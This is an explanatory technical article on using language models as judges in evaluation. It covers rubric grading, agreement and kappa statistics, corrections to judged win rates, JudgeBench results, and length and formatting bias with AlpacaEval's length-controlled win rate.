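| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 0.144 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 0.226 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 |
| One physician against another | 0.756 | 0.235 |

All nine set-ups had a higher F1 than the two physicians had with each other. This does not make the graders better than a physician, because Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with the settled verdicts, but compared the physicians with each other before anyone had settled their disagreements. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same F1 but different score errors. A wrong verdict on a 10-point criterion moves the score more than one on a 2-point criterion, and errors in the same direction add up.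 Reasoning before the verdict helped GPT-4 with mathematics in 2023 but did not help Qwen3.8-27B here.

### Gains and losses compared with a win rate

Rubric grading does not require researchers to choose a baseline or replace it once the variants are much better than it. It takes only one pass per model, but atomic criteria multiply the number of calls. Agnoli and colleagues used 41,180 GPT-4.1 requests to grade 3,474 answers, or about 12 per answer. At that rate, comparing every pair of models once takes fewer calls than rubric grading when there are fewer than 25 models.

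The larger gain is that a researcher can see which kinds of criteria lost points. The AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% on accuracy criteria and 21.6% on completeness criteria, so they left out much more than they got wrong. When a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

The same breakdown can show what a training method changed. Hisada and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter versions of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, one of which reasons before it answers. With Qwen3.8-27B as the grader, the reasoning version's pass rate on completeness criteria was 19 percentage points higher, but it did no better on communication. A win rate would have combined both results in one number.

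The main disadvantage of rubric scores compared with pairwise comparisons is that they depend more on how strict the judge is. In a pairwise comparison, a strict judge is strict with both answers, so much of the effect cancels. A rubric score of 60% from one judge may correspond to 45% from another, so a researcher who switches judges halfway through a project has to regrade the earlier variants.

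Score differences measured with one judge can vary less between judges than the scores themselves. Hisada and colleagues graded nine models with both Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, using a machine-translated rubric and a version adapted for Japan. The two graders gave the same verdict on only 86.0% of criteria, but the gain from switching to the adapted rubric was almost identical under both (+0.035 and +0.036).

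### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Differences in strictness were large in a study of medical advice in Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) used 524 requests for clinical advice from Rwandan community health workers and about 3,000 answers from five language models and local clinicians. Six other Rwandan clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on the same 11 criteria for every question, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, possible harm and understanding of the local context. Two clinicians scored each answer independently and then discussed any scores that were more than one point apart. Five language-model judges received the same criteria and four examples of human scoring.

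Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient than the clinicians, with 5.81 times their odds of giving a higher score, while GPT-5 was much harsher, with 0.33 times their odds. If clinicians gave a 4 or 5 to half of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give those scores to about 85% and GPT-5 to about 25%. Claude 4.1 Opus came closest to the clinicians, with an odds ratio of 0.88.

Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. A weighted combination of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma met it on 5, but Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so 5 may be too high.

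All five judges failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score when the clinicians found bias in some. Every judge except GPT-5 was also too lenient on irrelevant content. A judge can match the clinicians' average score and still disagree with them on individual answers. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.22 between a judge and a clinician and 0.32 between two clinicians.

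For answers in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, the gap between judge and clinicians grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude was the most expensive judge, at about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

OpenAI had reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 consensus criteria in HealthBench. Williams and colleagues point out that those criteria are yes-or-no questions about particular content, while a 1-to-5 score for understanding the local context requires the judge to know that context already. The studies also set different standards, since OpenAI compared the grader's agreement with the agreement between individual physicians, while Williams and colleagues required average scores close to a consensus that clinicians had reached by discussion. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the judges were tested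 rather than from the rubrics.

### What a checklist misses

Specific criteria can give the judge knowledge it may lack, but that knowledge can be wrong or apply only in another place. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain comes from Brazil, and its rubric gives 9 points for naming the Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues translated the case into Japanese and graded an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 that correctly told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with a rubric adapted to Japan. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated emergency criterion and 48 met the adapted one.

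HealthBench also contains clear mistakes. Hisada and colleagues found one rubric that gave both +7 and −10 points for the same advice to stop a medication, so any answer that gave the advice lost 3 points. Another rubric deducted 8 points for useful first-aid instructions. The 18 models still ranked in a similar order under the translated and adapted rubrics, but a stable ranking of very different models is weak evidence that the individual criteria are right.

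Even a correct rubric covers only what its writers anticipated. To test this, Farrow and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, then had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite insert one clinical error into each answer while changing as little else as possible. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve reviewers, among them doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

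The original and altered answers often received the same score. In one example, an answer that recommended a hundred times the safe dose scored about as well as the safe version, because no criterion checked the dose. The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the fact that the error had changed. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking claims against retrieved sources both helped, but they also flagged some of the original answers. Researchers also use rubric scores as training rewards, which likewise don't penalize errors that no criterion covers.

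Quality can also depend on how the parts of an answer fit together. A legal memo may mention every required point and still argue badly. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced answers to 30 real legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys supplied 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments. The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the correct order and 0 on average for a random one. Pairwise judgments reached 0.908 and rubric scores only 0.150, and language-model graders showed the same pattern. The study is small and treats the intended order as correct, but its results favour pairwise comparison for work of this kind, with controls for the order in which answers are shown.

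Writing good criteria takes expert time, so researchers often ask a model to write them. *RubricBench* (2026) tests how well this works on pairs of answers for which people's preferences are known. A judge chooses between the two answers using either its own criteria or human-written ones, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that, on this benchmark, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 60.3% of pairs with its own criteria and Gemini 3 Flash in 60.1%. An open model reached 59.0% with its own criteria and 83.1% with human-written ones, so most of its errors came from its criteria. On questions about when to refuse and which safety warnings to give, GPT-5.4 reached 51.2% with its own criteria, while the open model reached 92.5% with human-written ones.

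Giving the judge more computation did not close the gap in *RubricBench*, likely because models write sensible but overly general criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes these criteria as generic and under-specified, and improves them by showing the model rubrics for similar questions. *Support Vector Rubrics* instead keeps criteria that distinguish the better answer in difficult pairs, which raised the open model's accuracy to 82.8%. This method still needs example pairs in which someone has already decided which answer is better.

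## Agreement with human ratings, and what it leaves open

A researcher who replaces human raters with a judge needs evidence that the judge's verdicts match the raters'. Papers usually report agreement, chance-corrected agreement or rank correlation, which measure different things. A judge can score well on any of them and still favour the worse of two variants.

### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

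Agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It depends on how researchers count pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a strict version, in which the judge must pick the human-preferred answer in both orders, and a looser one, which takes one of the two verdicts at random. Suppose a judge picks the human-preferred answer in both orders on 60% of pairs, in one order on 25% and in neither on 15%. It scores 60% on the strict version and, on average, 72.5% on the looser one.

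Wei and colleagues tested judges on two datasets that researchers use to compare preference-learning methods, one of summaries and one of helpful replies. The wording of the prompt affected the results so much that they treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. They called the judges' agreement with human ratings mediocre.

Some matches occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

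κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the person chose independently, each giving each verdict at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If people prefer a variant on 90% of prompts and a broken judge always picks the variant, agreement is 90%, but p_e is also 90%, so kappa is 0. High agreement can be misleading in safety tests for the same reason, because harmful answers are rare.

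Lopsided data are common in ordinary comparisons too. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses 5,360 human votes on GPT-4 Turbo against other models, of which GPT-4 Turbo won about 76%. A rule that always picked GPT-4 Turbo would therefore agree with people about 76% of the time without reading any answers. GPT-5.2, judging the answers, agreed with people on 68.34% of the full dataset. Agreement rates like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often the favourite wins.

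Rank correlation measures whether the judge puts whole models in the same order as people do. Spearman's version compares each model's two ranks, which differ by d, across n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If a judge orders twenty models correctly except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is still above 0.99, but a researcher comparing those two models would get the wrong answer. Rank correlation can rise when the evaluation method improves, as it did for AlpacaEval when Dubois and colleagues controlled for answer length.

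An automatic judge can rank models in the same order as people do and still judge individual answers poorly, because errors on single answers can cancel in a model's average. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which several automatic metrics reached a rank correlation of 1 across systems, while their agreement with people on individual answers ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. The paper also points out that researchers validate judges on existing systems, then rely on them to recognise better systems that don't exist yet.

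The choice of measure can also change which judge looks good enough. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof should pass, at about a hundredth of the cost ($0.0016 per proof against $0.162). But Opus was better at ranking individual proofs. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

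### What GPT-4 and people agreed on in 2023

Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on MT-Bench with and without ties. The table gives their results for the first turn of each conversation, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Who is compared (MT-Bench, 2023) | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pairwise, and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| GPT-4, single-answer grades, and a person | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) |
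| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The figures without ties exclude declared ties and pairs on which GPT-4's verdict was inconsistent when the answers swapped places. These exclusions remove 36% of the comparisons between pairwise GPT-4 and a person, probably the closest ones. The 85% therefore applies to pairs where both GPT-4 and the person had a clear preference. Corrected for the agreement expected from random verdicts, GPT-4's agreement with people is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

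When ties are excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human raters only four points more often than the raters agreed with each other. That gap would be a little under two standard errors if the votes were independent, but they weren't entirely independent because the same 58 raters cast them. On the second turn, with ties counted, the raters agreed with each other slightly more often (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%). The data support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

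A judge can match people better than people match each other if it usually sides with the majority. If each question has a majority verdict and each person independently gives it with the same probability, that probability must be about 89% for two people to agree 81% of the time. To agree with one such person 85% of the time, GPT-4 would have to give the majority verdict on about 94% of questions. This calculation assumes that GPT-4 and people make their errors independently, and it fails if they make the same mistakes.

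Figures from Chatbot Arena for 2023 were similar. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with voters in 87% of comparisons, Claude-v1 in 84% and GPT-3.5 in 83%. These figures cover only the comparisons in which both the judge and the voter picked a winner, which were 63% of the total for GPT-4, 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Claude-v1. With ties counted, GPT-4's lead was larger, with 64% agreement against 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude-v1.

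The quality gap between the two models affected agreement more than the choice of measure did. Zheng and colleagues plotted GPT-4's agreement with people for each pair of models, excluding ties. Agreement rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Their six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no post-training, to GPT-4. Almost any judge can tell those two apart, and such easy pairs raise the average agreement.

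Variants of one model rarely differ that much in quality, so the relevant agreement rate for post-training research is near 70%, or a kappa of about 0.4 if each variant wins half the time. This rate is for GPT-4 in 2023. Newer judges may do better, but a paper that reports only average agreement across very different models gives no evidence that they do.

### How 82% agreement can reverse a result

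Suppose people prefer a new variant's answers to the baseline's on 45% of 2,000 prompts, with no ties. The variant is worse and the researcher should drop it. The judge also prefers the variant on 90% of the prompts where people do, but it wrongly prefers the variant on 25% of the prompts where people prefer the baseline.

| | Judge picks variant | Judge picks baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
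| People prefer variant | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| People prefer baseline | 275 | 825 | 1,100 |
| Total | 1,085 | 915 | 2,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 1,635 of the 2,000 prompts, or about 82%, with a kappa of 0.64. Both figures are close to GPT-4's on MT-Bench when ties are excluded. Yet the judge prefers the worse model on 1,085 of the prompts, or 54%, so the researcher keeps that model.

Two kinds of error produce this result. The judge awards the variant 275 false wins and misses 90 true ones. Agreement depends on the sum of the two, while the win rate depends on their difference:

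agreement = 1 − (false wins + missed wins) / prompts

judged win rate = true win rate + (false wins − missed wins) / prompts

The difference of 185 prompts adds just over nine points to the variant's win rate. If the judge had made errors at the same 18% rate in both directions, it would have reported 47%, which is too close to 50% but on the correct side. Unequal error rates can therefore reverse a small difference that equal rates would only hide.

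A judge's agreement with people limits how far its reported win rate can be from the true one. If they agree on 82% of prompts, the difference is at most 18 points in either direction. At 70% agreement, the figure for similar models in 2023, the limit is 30 points. Real judges' errors partly cancel, so the difference is usually smaller, but agreement alone doesn't show by how much.

As with position bias, more prompts don't solve the problem. With 2,000 prompts the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the 95% interval around 54% excludes both 50% and the true value of 45%.

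### Correcting the win rate with human labels

If the researcher knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true win rate. The observed win rate is 0.90 times the true one plus 0.25 times the share of prompts the variant loses. Solving for the true win rate gives

(0.5425 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.45.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where doctors want to know how common a disease is but have only an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that the direction of the error depends on the true win rate. With the rates in the example, the judge overstates true win rates below 71% and understates those above it. Any variant that people prefer on more than 38.5% of prompts appears to beat the baseline.

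The two error rates have to come from prompts on which both people and the judge compared this variant with this baseline. Suppose the researcher instead used rates from last month's variant, for which the judge confirmed 90% of wins and counted only 15% of losses as wins. The correction then gives (0.5425 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 52%, and the worse model still appears to win. Error rates are likely to change between variants in post-training, because a new training method often changes the style of the answers, and the judge's errors may depend on style.

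A researcher who has human labels for the new variant could also estimate directly from them how often people prefer it. If people label 200 prompts chosen at random, this estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the researcher instead uses those labels to estimate the judge's error rates and corrects its verdicts on 2,000 other prompts, the standard error is about 4.5 points. The second method is less precise because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, not people's preference for the variant.

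Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone. If the two models are equally good and the judge errs equally often in both directions, it has to agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs, even with unlimited prompts. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, and none was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. When they used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate two similar variants.

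Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the human labels for both purposes. A later version, PPI++, estimates the win rate as

human win rate on the labelled prompts + λ × (judge's win rate on the unlabelled prompts − judge's win rate on the labelled prompts).

The human labels give the basic estimate, and the judge's verdicts show whether the labelled prompts happened to be unusually easy or hard for the variant. If people prefer the variant on 42% of the 200 labelled prompts, and the judge prefers it on 52% of those and 54.25% of the 2,000 others, the labelled prompts were probably a little hard for it. The estimate is corrected by adding the judge's 2.25-point difference multiplied by a weight λ, which depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. In this example the best λ is about 0.6, so the estimate becomes 42% + 0.6 × 2.25 points, or about 43.4%.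 If the judge's verdicts don't help predict the human ones, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

The standard error in this example is about 2.8 points, so 200 human labels combined with the judge give about the same precision as 320 human labels alone. This saves about 120 labels, far fewer than dropping human raters altogether would save.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works if the labelled prompts have a different true win rate from the rest, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that case. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the judge's error rates differ between models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with a known answer to every question. The judges marked each answer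 right or wrong without comparing it with a rival answer, but the algebra is the same. The table shows the results for biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, biology (2026) | Estimate, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Older correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
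| Older correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made the wrong result worse. It divides by Youden's J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the worked example J was 0.65. For Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge accepted Gemma's right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. PPI++ recovered the correct sign, but its interval still excluded the true value.

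Mathematics was an easier case, since the two models were almost equally accurate and J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. But the raw verdicts and the shared correction both falsely showed a clear lead for Qwen, while the PPI++ intervals included the true difference. Fiedler recommends that papers report J for each model, the difference in J between models, and intervals for both. If J is low or the difference is large, researchers should weaken their claims instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

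Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for a researcher who can have people label a random sample of the same prompts for each new variant. The labelled and unlabelled prompts then have the same expected win rate, so the objection from Lee and colleagues does not apply. Most versions of the method assume that the researcher decides what to label without looking at earlier votes, and collecting extra labels for the models that look closest breaks that assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to model pairs chosen in this way.

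### Judging answers that are objectively right or wrong

All these measures treat the human verdict as correct. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) replaced human votes with answers that a program can check. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. From these they built 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so differences in style gave the judge little help.

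The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which Tan and colleagues describe as little better than guessing. A judge that guesses once per pair and keeps its answer scores 50%, but one that guesses separately in each order is right both times on only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o therefore did better than the comparison with 50% suggests.

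Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. With the Arena-Hard prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored 64.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 (2025) scored 73.1%, o1-preview (2024) 75.4%, and o3-mini (2025) 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting and 70.6% at its lowest. At the highest setting, o3-mini chose correctly on all 42 coding pairs, though that is a small sample.

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they answered the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at solving coding questions (88%) than at judging them (64%), but the models compared were better at judging mathematics than at solving it. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answers, its judging score fell to 44.8%. A judge is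 therefore least reliable on the questions it finds hard, which are also the ones where a stronger variant would show its improvement.

Judges in 2026 are still uneven at finding mistakes. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested models on Hard2Verify, a benchmark where they have to find faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. On a balanced F1 score with a maximum of 100, GPT-5.4 reached 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. When Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. This suggests that a strong general model can still miss more than a third of the mistakes in difficult reasoning. The scores aren't comparable with JudgeBench's because the task is different.

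### Whether human votes are the right standard

Tan and colleagues argue that human votes are a poor standard for hard questions. They think a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2" because it attempts the question, and "Madrid" is better than both. Crowd voters with little time can't check a long proof or a piece of code, so they may choose the longer or more plausible answer. A judge that agrees with these voters has learned to reward the same surface features.

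MT-Bench offers some evidence that human verdicts contain mistakes. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some may have noticed an error they had missed, while others may have deferred to a fluent explanation, which Dietz and colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because raters saw GPT-4's explanation only when they disagreed with it. A better test would also show them explanations for verdicts known to be wrong.

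Shared preferences make the problem harder to detect. Companies train judge models partly on human preferences, so a judge may like long or confident answers for the same reason voters do. This raises its agreement with people even when both are wrong. The statistical corrections don't remove this error, because they estimate what human raters would have chosen. In the worked example, 45% is the share of prompts on which people prefer the variant, so it measures quality only as well as their votes do.

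Open requests such as the Hawaii travel post, however, have no answer key, and if the aim is an assistant that people like to use, their preferences are part of what the researcher wants to measure. JudgeBench deliberately leaves out this kind of quality, so a judge could score 100% on it and still choose the duller of two travel posts.

The right standard therefore depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that a training method makes answers more accurate needs answer keys or experts with time to check, while one who wants to show that users prefer the new model needs votes from those users. Many prompts call for both accuracy and style, and a single vote doesn't show which one decided it. Asking raters to judge correctness separately from overall preference would help, if they can check the facts.

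## Length and formatting bias

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what the added content justifies. Judging every pair in both orders does not remove it. Formatting bias is a preference for lists, headings, bold type and other markup regardless of content. Some papers call these verbosity bias and style bias. Both matter in post-training because a new training method often changes the length and formatting of a model's answers, so a variant can beat the baseline without giving users better answers.

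### When a preference for length is an error

A simple correlation between length and win rate does not prove that a judge is biased, because longer answers are often better. If someone asks how to prepare for a job interview, eight good suggestions usually help more than three, and a judge is right to prefer the longer answer. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, a judge that prefers an answer with four paragraphs of history is wrong.

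Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two cases. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and politeness, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer the instruction does not already determine. It usually grows with length.

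To separate the effect of length from that of information, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions in different ways and then judge those answers against its ordinary ones. Repeating the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers that covered every relevant aspect of the question beat the ordinary ones, and brief answers did worse. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo favored the extra information that usually comes with length, not length alone.

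This does not show whether the extra information was useful. Entropy does not distinguish true details from invented ones, and it does not depend on what the user wanted to know. Hu and colleagues also wrote a short prompt that asks for a richly detailed, relevant and logical answer. With it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 70.16%, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 34.32% to 56.50%. Neither model had any new training, yet both gained more than 20 points, which would be a very good result for a new training method.

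### Padding and verbosity with GPT-4 judges

Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original list. Each judge then compared the padded answer with the original answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it for 2 (8.7%).

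With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be between about 2% and 27%. Repetition is also a crude kind of padding. A judge may reject an answer that repeats a list in other words but still prefer one padded with new but unnecessary sentences.

Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested a more ordinary kind of verbosity. On AlpacaEval, where the judge compares each answer with a baseline model's, they told models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. When it was also the model under test, its win rate was 22.9% with the concise instruction, 50% by definition with neither instruction, and 64.3% with the verbose one.

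The 41-point swing is more than twenty times the standard error on 805 prompts, and it was large enough to change the order of models. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, far below GPT-4 Turbo, but with the verbose instruction it scored 24.4% and passed the concise GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the swing may be deserved, because concise answers can leave out things readers want. Dubois and colleagues did not have people rate the same answers, so the test does not show how much human ratings would also change.

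### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues therefore estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They use the judge's verdicts to estimate how much length contributed, then remove that contribution.

Their tool is logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum z into a probability:

logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

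A sum of 0 gives 50%, a positive sum gives more and a negative sum gives less. The Bradley–Terry formula is the case in which z is the difference between two ratings. For a model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, the regression is

P(judge prefers m) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

where

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ_m × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s)

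instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term measures how much better or worse m is than the baseline when length and instruction make no difference.

In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences. Dividing by s puts the difference on a common scale, where 1 means one standard deviation longer than the baseline's answer. The tanh function squeezes that value into the range from −1 to 1, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.

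The instruction term accounts for the baseline doing better on some prompts than on others. For example, the baseline may be strong at coding, so most models lose to it on coding prompts. γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ values control how much that difficulty affects each model. Accounting for difficulty makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two steps. They first estimate the prompt difficulties from all models together. They then hold those fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the old scores. With 120 models and 805 prompts, the regression has 1,165 parameters, estimated from 96,600 comparisons.

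To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(model term + instruction term)

In an invented example, the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0 and the length term is 0.76, which is its value when φ is 1 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The sum is 0.36, so the judge prefers the model's answer with a probability of 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the probability is 40%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer. If its answer were two standard deviations longer, the probability would rise only to 64%, because tanh flattens out. If it were one standard deviation shorter, the probability would be 24%.

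Like an ordinary win rate, the corrected score is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and it changes from p to 1 − p when the model and the baseline trade places. This is because the two remaining terms are zero in the first case and change sign in the second. Dividing a raw win rate by answer length would break both properties.

### What the correction changed

The table shows the win rates of five models under each of the two instructions and with neither. Each cell gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled one.

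| Model (judge: GPT-4 Turbo, 2024) | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to about 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Across 38 models that were on both leaderboards, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on public votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for that increase was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence is stronger for the drop in sensitivity to verbosity. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard", since its voters may also reward surface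 features.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its correction for length bias with two simpler ones. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's and the baseline's responses. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for the prompts on which the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those on which it wrote less.

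| Method (judge: GPT-4 Turbo, 2024) | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across the three instructions | Points gained by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column comes from a deliberate attack. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Because the short answers lost and the answers of normal length won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. To limit this, they added a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression explain losses by the model term first. The penalty reduced the altered set's score to 12.2% and had almost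 no effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated.

### Objections to the length-controlled win rate

The correction works best when a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If a variant writes more on every prompt, the regression has to extrapolate to equal length. Dubois and colleagues note a similar problem with the length-balanced win rate, which becomes unstable when one of its two groups is small. Because the tanh curve has a fixed shape, the regression can still estimate the effect of length when all the answers are longer, provided that some are much longer than others and the assumed shape is right. If the length difference barely varies, the regression cannot distinguish a better model from a more verbose one, and the penalty on the length coefficient φ will tend to make it attribute the effect of length to the model's quality.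 A researcher can check for this problem by counting the prompts on which the variant wrote less than the baseline.

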